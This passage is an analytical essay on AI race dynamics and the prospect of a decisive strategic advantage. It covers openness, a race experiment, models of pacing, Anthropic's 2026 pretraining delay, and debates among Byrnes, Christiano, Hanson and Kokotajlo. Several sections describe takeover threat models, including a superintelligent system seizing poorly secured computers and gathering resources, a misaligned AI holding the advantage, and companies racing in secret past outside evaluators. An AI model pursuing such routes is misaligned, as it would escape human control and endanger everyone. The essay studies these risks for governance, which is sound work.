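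If advanced AI could cure diseases and lengthen lives, faster progress matters a great deal to people alive today, nearly 1% of whom die each year. But it also leaves less time to prepare for the dangers. Bostrom considers both effects fairly weak, because a little more openness would change the speed of progress only modestly.

He worries more that openness would tighten the race. Suppose a developer has finished a powerful system but needs another six months to build and test a way of controlling it. A developer with a year's lead can do this work, but one whose competitors are only weeks behind must either skip it or let somebody less careful go first. The same applies to a safety measure that makes the system slower. If many developers are close to the front, at least one of them will probably be willing to go ahead without safeguards.

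But openness also makes it harder for one small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself, and it lets outsiders look for dangers that a system's developers have missed. Bostrom suspects that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get far more feedback on whether a system works than on whether it is safe. Developers who expect to share in a competitor's success also have less reason to hurry. In the 2013 model, this lowers the enmity, e, so openness that halved the lead would do no harm if it also halved e.

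Openness would also change which groups are most likely to win. If everyone had the same algorithms, the remaining differences would be in computers and data, which would favour rich companies and governments. But if only one more idea were needed, a small group could add it to what everyone else had published. In a completely secret race, each group would have to discover everything for itself, and large groups would have a much bigger advantage.

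Bostrom tentatively concludes that developers should share their safety methods, goals and plans for governing AI, but that sharing science and code could be dangerous near the end of the race. Sharing them early is less risky, because the ideas would probably have spread by the end anyway. A developer could therefore start open and become secretive later. But he points out that a promise to share is not credible if the developer can withdraw it. OpenAI did become more secretive, so its competitors now have little reason to rely on such promises.

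The evidence that openness narrows leads is much better than the evidence that it reduces enmity. DeepSeek's published methods and weights helped other laboratories within months, but nobody has a good measure of enmity. Bostrom also recommends that competitors own shares in one another, which would reduce enmity without giving away methods. Google's investment in Anthropic is a partial example.

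### An experiment with 338 players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited players online and paired them to act as competing technology companies. In each round, the two players simultaneously chose between safe and unsafe development.

A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more straight away:

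| Own choice | Payment if the opponent is safe | Payment if the opponent is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After that, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race had nine. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of the experiment's currency, and the two split the prize if they tied. But a winner, or a player who tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability was

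q = p × (unsafe rounds / all rounds)

where p was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. A player with six unsafe choices in nine rounds had a 60% risk of a setback when p was 90%.

The prize was large compared with the payments in each round, so it was worth being slightly less safe than the opponent. Against someone who always chose safe, one unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to win by half a step, and it carried only a 10% risk of a setback even in the most dangerous version. The follower in the 2013 model reasons in a similar way.

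Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players were about as likely to choose unsafe when p was 60% as when it was 90%. Their general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured beforehand with a separate test, did not predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards, and the clearest was imitation. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen the safe option, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made an unsafe choice.

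The effect of falling behind was less certain. When both players had just chosen safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis took account of each player's first choice, and not significant (p = 0.113) when it didn't. The pattern did not hold for players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe opponent. Their estimated tendency to choose unsafe again rose slightly with the size of their lead. The study's title therefore overstates the evidence about falling behind, and the evidence for imitation is stronger.

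These patterns came from a search after the main predictions had failed, so they need to be tested again with new players. The experiment also left out the shared danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could harm every company and everyone else. People might be more careful if their choices could ruin their opponent too, or less careful if they could share the blame.

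### When companies can respond to each other

Teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety once, but real companies can speed up or slow down as they watch their competitors. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models this with two companies that can change their speed at any moment to anything between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (racing).

Safety research advances at its own steady speed, g, which is slower than racing. There is no danger as long as the more capable company stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both companies' profits. Until then, a company with capability A and a competitor with capability B earn profits in proportion to

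exp(αA − βB)

where α sets how much a company gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its competitor's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both companies earn more when both advance equally.

They summarise the danger of racing in one number, λ, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing just as bad as it is under the actual, changing risk. Two conditions then determine what the companies can do:

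- Both can settle into pacing, which means advancing only as fast as safety research, if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β).
- Both can settle into racing if λ is at most (1 − g)α.

The first threshold is lower because it compares two companies racing with two companies pacing. The second applies to a company whose competitor will race regardless, so slowing down would give up profit growth without getting the competitor to slow down too. Between the thresholds, both outcomes are possible, and the companies can get stuck in a race even though both would prefer to pace.

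In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The danger, λ, is 0.9, which lies between them. One company is level with safety research and 0.1 ahead of its competitor. These are the values of its choices, per unit of its current profit:

| What the leader does | What the competitor does | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | 0.345 |
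| Paces until the competitor catches up | Then paces too | 0.370 |
| Paces until the competitor catches up, then races | Races throughout | 0.340 |

The leader takes the same first step in the last two rows. Whether it gains by slowing down depends on what its competitor does after catching up.

Whether a big lead encourages caution depends on whether the leader can slow down without losing it. In the 2013 model, a careful leader still wins. In this model, the follower always races to close the gap, so a leader that slows down gives up its whole lead, and a larger lead is worth more. In the same example, the formulas imply that a leader more than about 0.29 ahead would do better to keep racing, even if its competitor were certain to pace after catching up.

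If capabilities have already moved beyond what safety research can handle, the risk continues during a pause until safety research catches up. A leader whose capabilities are only slightly beyond that limit will stop and wait. If safety research is very far behind, the leader would lose so much by waiting that it races on despite the danger.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a company develops a capability and when it deploys it, which is when its competitor can first see it. During that delay, a company could race in secret and build a lead before anyone responded. With the numbers above and a disaster rate that stays at 0.9 whenever capabilities are above the safe level, pacing breaks down if the delay is longer than about 0.61 of the time a racing company needs to gain one unit of capability. By then, a cheating company would have a hidden lead of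 about 0.3. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company could prevent this by reporting on internal models.

Information about a competitor therefore reduces the danger in this model, though it usually increases it in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Both results can be right because the models give developers different chances to respond. A team that chooses only once can use the information only to undercut its competitor, while a company that can keep responding can also check that the competitor has slowed down. Real developers respond to one another, so the 2026 model is the better guide to whether they should reveal their internal capabilities. But it covers only two companies, and an agreement among several would probably be harder to maintain.

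### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic slowed part of its work in November 2026, nine months after it had dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind. In September, its chief executive had called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for safety research. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have.

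On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to alignment and related projects. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop better ones.

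In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic did not stop its other research, so it could presumably start training in January with better methods than it had in November and make up most of the lost time.

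The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept to it for every new model. Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would lose little during each wait because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Neither measure comes close to the year or two that Amodei wanted. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström compares Anthropic to a driver who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

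The forecasts depend on uncertain assumptions about how fast AI will improve itself, and they estimate only when dangerous capabilities will arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of its next model, or to make the model more trustworthy, the delay could be worth much more than two or three days.

Under the 2013 model, Anthropic should delay only as long as its lead allows. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's lead in the public rankings was only weeks old. If the delay set Anthropic back six weeks, the model could explain the decision only if enmity was low or if Anthropic's unreleased models were further ahead. Even a small lead would have been enough if the delay set it back only two or three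 days. The forecast therefore makes the delay easier to explain, but also weaker evidence that Anthropic will make large sacrifices for safety.

If companies behave like the players in the experiment, Anthropic's competitors should be somewhat more likely to choose caution after Anthropic does, and those furthest behind should be the least willing. In the first days of December, it was too early to tell whether this would happen. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had all voiced support for pacing after the September essay, but voicing support for a slowdown is much easier than delaying a model.

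In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it makes sense for a company to slow down alone if the danger is very high or if its competitor will slow down in response. Outside evaluators would make that response more likely, so Anthropic's decision to admit them fits the model well. But the model implies that Anthropic should go back to racing if nobody follows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's race to superintelligence induces others to race. The model partly supports him, since between the two thresholds each company races only because it expects the other to.

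### Investors, customers and staff

All three studies treat a company as a single player, although investors, customers and employees can each make caution easier or harder. In the first two models, a company that takes more care never gains capability from it. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of a delay, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. This is weak evidence that investors like caution, because Amodei announced several things at once and investors may have thought the delay too short to matter.

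The delay didn't affect the models Anthropic already sells, so its customers lost nothing immediately. They could still leave if a competitor released something better before Anthropic's next model was ready. Fudenberg and Koh assume that profits depend only on the two companies' capabilities, but real customers also care about price, reliability and the trouble of switching. A company with loyal customers can therefore wait longer than its technical lead alone would suggest.

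Staff may matter most, because they can change the lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks new recruits to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, caution can add to a company's capability by attracting good researchers, and competition for staff can spread safety measures. He has an obvious stake in this argument, but many AI researchers want a slower pace. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

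Researchers who want to work on the most capable models may leave a company that slows down. Some of the people Anthropic moved to alignment work could find frontier model jobs elsewhere within weeks. If they left, they would take their knowledge with them, and Anthropic would lose more of its lead than it would from the delay alone.

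## Whether a small group could take a lead that nobody can close

Anthropic's delay was risky because its competitors were close enough to catch up. A developer with a decisive strategic advantage would not have that problem. Nick Bostrom uses the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. Small groups have reached several AI results first, but none has gained anything close to that power. Researchers have argued since 2008 about whether one could.

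How large a lead must be to be decisive depends on the period. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology powerful enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Dominating the world may also be much harder than threatening to destroy it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. But it had few of them at first, and the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and industry to Germany, so it isn't clear that even this monopoly was decisive.

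### Bostrom on the size of the project and the length of its lead

Bostrom compares a project's lead with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In earlier technology races the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead, according to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of his chapter. Such a lead would be ample if the takeoff lasted a week, but if it lasted twenty years, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

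A lead of a given number of months also matters more as progress speeds up. If two projects double their capability every month and one is three months ahead, the leader is eight times as capable. If both double every week instead, a three-month lead makes the leader about 8,000 times as capable. A competitor that begins its takeoff before the leader has finished may therefore still be too far behind to catch up.

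Bostrom thought that even a competitor that watched the leader closely would need months to change its approach. One reader of Grace's summary objected that a competitor with the leader's code could run it. Another replied that the competitor might not realise in time that it needed to, or might have different computers.

Bostrom leaves open how large the winning project would be, but it could be quite small if most of the necessary ideas were already public. He also distinguishes the people who work on a project from those who control it. Very few of the Manhattan Project's workers, for example, had any say in how the bomb was used. A huge company could likewise put a handful of executives in control.

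Governments that expected a takeoff would want to monitor the leading projects or take them over. Bostrom thinks they could easily find a very large project but might miss a small one that had been secret from the start. Governments might also fail to see the danger, especially if companies and academics lobbied against treating their research as dangerous.

### The case for a small group

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case for a small group. He debated it with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog in 2008 and in person in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is slang for a sudden leap in AI capability. Yudkowsky thought advanced AI was more likely to come from a small team with a key insight than from a large industry. He argued that once the team's program became good at AI research, it would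 improve itself and could leave everyone else behind within weeks or months.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, defends a revised version of this view in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025). He doesn't expect large language models to become superintelligent. He expects somebody to discover a different method that resembles the way the human brain learns. His argument for a small group has four premises:

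1. A fairly simple and very powerful learning method remains undiscovered. Byrnes' evidence is the human brain. Its cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building it fit in the genome. People with this one design invented farming, science and computers, although evolution never prepared them for any of these. Nobody has yet turned a theory of the cortex into a program that can do the same.
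2. The method needs little computing power. From his estimate of the calculations a brain performs, Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run a system with human-level ability. He points out that different designs already need very different amounts of compute for the same performance, so the cost of today's models says little about the next method.
3. Its capabilities rise suddenly. Byrnes thinks that researchers would need between zero and 30 person-years of work, and at most about two years, to get from a system that is clearly relevant to general AI to superintelligence. Language models quickly became useful by imitating human text, but a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. Most of the difficulty would therefore come before it could do anything impressive. Afterwards its developers could make it larger, run it faster and copy it.
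4. Outsiders get almost no warning. Until shortly before the jump, the new system would look worse than existing language models, so few people would pay attention. Its developers would not need much revenue because their computers would be cheap, and they would rather improve the system than spend time turning an early version into a product.

Byrnes also writes that the new method would need a thousand times less training compute than the language models of 2022. Relative to GPT-4, that is about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ten H100s running at 40% of their nominal speed could complete this training in about two months. Many universities could afford that, and regulators who monitored only giant data centres would miss it.

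If all four premises are right, competitors might be unable to catch up even after learning the method. The first superintelligent system could take over poorly secured computers, make profitable trades that nobody else had noticed, and use what it gained to get more. Byrnes argues that a gradual spread of weaker systems wouldn't prevent this, because a much more capable one would find opportunities they had missed.

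However, the small group might not control the result. Byrnes expects such a system to be badly misaligned unless researchers make a breakthrough first. If it were misaligned, the AI would have the decisive strategic advantage, and its builders would be in as much danger as everyone else.

### The case against, and Byrnes' replies

Hanson doubted that one project could improve AI faster than the rest of the world combined. He expected AI to develop like earlier industries, in which many people improved many technologies and each invention helped others make the next. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the sequence from mechanical gears to steam engines to railways as an example.

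Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which needs its own well-made tools, and that a small project could not build thousands of these tools alone. He compared the idea that it could to a blacksmith in the year 1000 trying to forge the whole of modern industry as a single weapon. He had worked in AI for nine years and, as Grace quotes him, "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices.

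Byrnes answers that eight billion people have essentially the same brain design. A person can learn industrial design or how to operate a new kind of robot without needing a different brain design. A good enough learning method could likewise acquire most of the tools itself. This is a fair reply to the claim that each skill needs separate research, but people also rely on schools, books and colleagues, and a new AI would need some equivalent.

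Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, makes a more economic argument. In a section he contributed to Grace's summary, he writes that new technologies usually spread throughout the world or, in wartime, at least throughout a country or alliance. A small group with a useful invention can normally earn more by selling it widely than by keeping it. To outcompete everyone else, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity.

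That increase would give the team the equivalent of $10 trillion, still a modest fraction of the world's output. A company spending $80 billion a year would need only a 125-fold increase to reach that amount. Christiano's argument is therefore much stronger against a small group than against the companies that now lead.

A group might not have to outproduce the world, because it could instead steal money, persuade people to help it or gain control of an army. Readers of Grace's summary debated the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, which began with a few hundred soldiers. The Spanish also had local allies and carried diseases to which the inhabitants had no immunity. An AI could look for human allies too, so the need for help doesn't make the comparison useless. Christiano replied that to steal on this scale, the AI would have to be better at theft than the rest of the world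 was at preventing it.

He also argues that people rarely overlook a very profitable discovery for long. Byrnes concedes this but offers exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat, a new shape that became popular in 2025. None of these is nearly as valuable as superintelligence. Byrnes's best example is the nuclear chain reaction, which physicists could not have used before they understood the nucleus. A missing piece of theory might be delaying a new kind of AI in the same way. But even after Frisch and Peierls worked out that a bomb could be small, only an enormous project could build one.

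Byrnes also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved despite a $1 million prize. It was proved in November 2026, but the example still shows that intense interest from talented people doesn't guarantee a quick solution, because the problem had been open since 1859. However, the proof came from an employee of a large developer using the company's own model, and Byrnes doesn't expect the next AI method to appear that way.

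Christiano's remaining argument is that a powerful method would attract money before it became decisive. Somebody would build a weak version, find a use for it and get funding to improve it. A comment on *Foom & Doom 1* applies this to Byrnes' scenario. Developers could combine an early brain-like method with language models or train it partly by imitation. They would also try it on huge clusters long before anyone had made it efficient enough for a gaming GPU. The commenter expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before a small group could train a superintelligence cheaply.

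The reply also gives a reason to doubt the sudden jump. Game-playing programs took years to get from the level of good human players to that of the best. Even with the method behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess and Go, getting far beyond the best human would probably take 30 to 300 times as much compute as reaching a skilled human level. A group that needed ten H100s to reach the skilled level would need 300 to 3,000 to reach the higher one in the same time. At $2 per GPU-hour, two weeks on 3,000 H100s would cost about $2 million. A start-up could pay that, so this objection alone doesn't rule out a small group.

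Byrnes asks what would hold the new method back for years once it begins to work, since adding processors, speeding up the system and making copies are all fairly easy. Neuroscientists have also already published a great deal about the details of the brain. The critics answer that an inefficient method can take years to refine even when its main idea is simple, as happened with language models. Slow refinement seems more likely to me than a finished method appearing all at once, but that depends on how similar the next method is to the last.

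### How the predictions have done so far

Yudkowsky's prediction has been a poor guide to who would build the leading systems. Large, well-funded companies built them, with far more computing power than a small team could afford. But he was predicting how superintelligence would arrive, so the record up to 2026 can't refute him. He was right to expect that general learning methods could replace many separately designed tools, although he acknowledged in 2021 that deep learning had become general much sooner than he had argued to Hanson.

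Hanson was right that progress would depend on many contributors and that better hardware would drive much of it. Attention, for example, came from Montreal, the Transformer from Google and GPT-3 from OpenAI. But his 2014 estimate that software might take centuries to rival human abilities was far too slow. He also underestimated how much architecture matters. The Transformer's advantage over older networks appears to be large and to grow with scale.

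Christiano's general picture fits the record best. AI became a large business while it was still far from giving anyone control of the world, and investors paid for bigger systems as soon as smaller ones looked promising. His most precise prediction, as Byrnes quotes it, is that world output will double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. This remains untested because the world economy still takes about two decades to double.

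Supporters of the gradual view have suggested a rough way to weigh this evidence. Suppose a believer in a sudden jump thought that AI's annual economic impact just before the jump could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely. There are six such steps, and reaching $100 billion without a jump rules out four of them. This outcome had a one-in-three chance under the believer's assumptions but was expected under the gradual view, so the odds shift threefold towards the gradual view. Somebody who started at even odds should now give the gradual view a 75% chance.

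Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined revenue run rate of more than $105 billion in the summer of 2026, so AI has passed this mark if revenue is a fair measure of impact. But this calculation is a weak test of Byrnes' version, because he expects language models to earn a lot of money while the dangerous method earns none.

Byrnes expected his new method to take "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025, so it is too early to judge his main prediction. But he also expected language models to remain useful tools, like a search engine or a programmer's editor, and not to become autonomous researchers. That already looks wrong in mathematics, as the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture suggests. In a February 2026 interview, Byrnes still doubted that language models could keep building on their own new ideas for years, and a few proofs are not enough to settle that question.

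This mistake matters for small groups because, if language models can do original research, they may find the next AI method themselves. The companies with the best models and the most computers would then be well placed to find it first. Byrnes thinks people will find it instead, but he adds that the danger after the discovery would be much the same either way. He may be right about the danger, but a small group is less likely to lead if language models make the discovery.

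### Kokotajlo's model of hoarded ideas

A decisive lead might also develop gradually, without a sudden discovery. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, starts from Christiano's expectation that the arrival of advanced AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution but go 10 to 100 times faster. He argues that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world. He thinks, for example, that the Germany of 1939 could have defeated all the countries of 1910 together. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage.

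The usual objection is that a project can't pull ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answers with a simple model in which every project can use all public ideas as well as the ideas it has kept secret:

usable ideas = public ideas + own hoarded ideas

Suppose project A has 10 new ideas a year, project B has nine, and both publish half of them. Everyone else publishes 100.

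| Ideas per year | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| New ideas | 10 | 9 |
| Own ideas kept secret | 5 | 4.5 |
| New public ideas from all sources | 109.5 | 109.5 |
| Increase in usable ideas | 114.5 | 114 |

A's lead over B grows by 0.5 ideas a year, although A produces only about 8% of all new ideas. Public ideas don't affect the lead because both projects can use them. If A published nothing while B still published half, A's lead would grow by 5.5 ideas a year, because B would no longer get the five ideas a year that A had been publishing.

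Kokotajlo originally estimated a 30% or higher chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a future. He later found a serious mistake in his argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021). A lead measured in ideas can grow even as the time needed to close it shrinks. After ten years A is five ideas ahead, but B gains 114 usable ideas a year, so it needs only about 16 days to reach A's current total.

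He compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind provides most of the acceleration for both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks. The wind represents public research. When public research speeds up tenfold, a project needs about ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of months ahead.

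The correction weakens the case for small groups most, because nearly everything they use comes from other people. If nobody except A and B published anything, B would gain only 14 ideas a year, and A's five-idea lead would amount to about four months. Kokotajlo still thinks that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff could probably gain a decisive advantage. A group with a few graphics cards is very unlikely to do 30% of the world's AI research unless, as Byrnes expects, nobody else is working on the right method.

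The model also leaves out the effect of ideas on the speed of research. If A's secret ideas lead to better AI researchers, A will produce more than 10 ideas a year and its lead could grow much faster. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* takes a position between those of the sceptics and of people who expect an extremely rapid rise. It predicts a significant further acceleration at about the time AI surpasses the best human scientists and engineers, but its conclusions depend heavily on guesswork.

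### Leaks, departures and the need for money

Even a lead measured in ideas is easy to lose. In the example, A gains half an idea a year on B, so the gap stops growing if one of A's secret ideas reaches B every two years. If a researcher takes three secret ideas to B, A loses six years of gains. B also gets the researcher's future work. If the move lowers A's output from 10 ideas a year to 9.5 and raises B's from 9 to 9.5, the two groups produce new ideas at the same rate.

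Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that spying wouldn't become 10 to 100 times faster just because research did. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. But a model's weights are much easier to copy than a uranium plant. Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for a podcast, says security experts at the major AI laboratories have since told Kokotajlo that China has probably penetrated their companies already and could take what it wanted. If they are right, a laboratory could be well ahead of its commercial competitors and have almost no secrets from a foreign government.

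Selling products can also reveal ideas. Suppose A has ten ideas a year and must disclose 60% of them to earn money, while B has nine and discloses half. A keeps four and B keeps 4.5, so B gains half an idea a year on A even though A is more inventive. Companies can disclose less by selling access to a model without publishing how it works. Competitors can still study the model's answers, and open-weight models have usually caught up with released closed models within months.

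A project that doesn't sell products needs another source of money. Kokotajlo pointed to DeepMind, which was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. Safe Superintelligence is a more recent example. But if AI made the economy grow very quickly, competitors that sold their products would have much more to spend each year, and a fund that looked enormous at the start might soon be too small. Hoarding therefore favours a rich company or a government. A government could tax the companies that profited from public AI research and spend the money on its own secret project.

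Christiano accepts that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo replies in the *Review* that a company wouldn't have to fight the American government if it could gain control through lobbying and other political work. But a government would have many chances to stop a company it already knew about, and rival countries could sabotage a leading project with cyberattacks. A secret group of 15 people would be harder to stop, but it would have less money and influence to start with.

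Kokotajlo now recommends much less secrecy. In *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence that he discussed with Lawfare, he and his co-authors imagine the United States and China being extremely open with each other about AI research to avoid a race. In his model, the gap stops growing if both projects publish everything. This may have a drawback, because in the 2013 race model a smaller lead leaves less room for caution.
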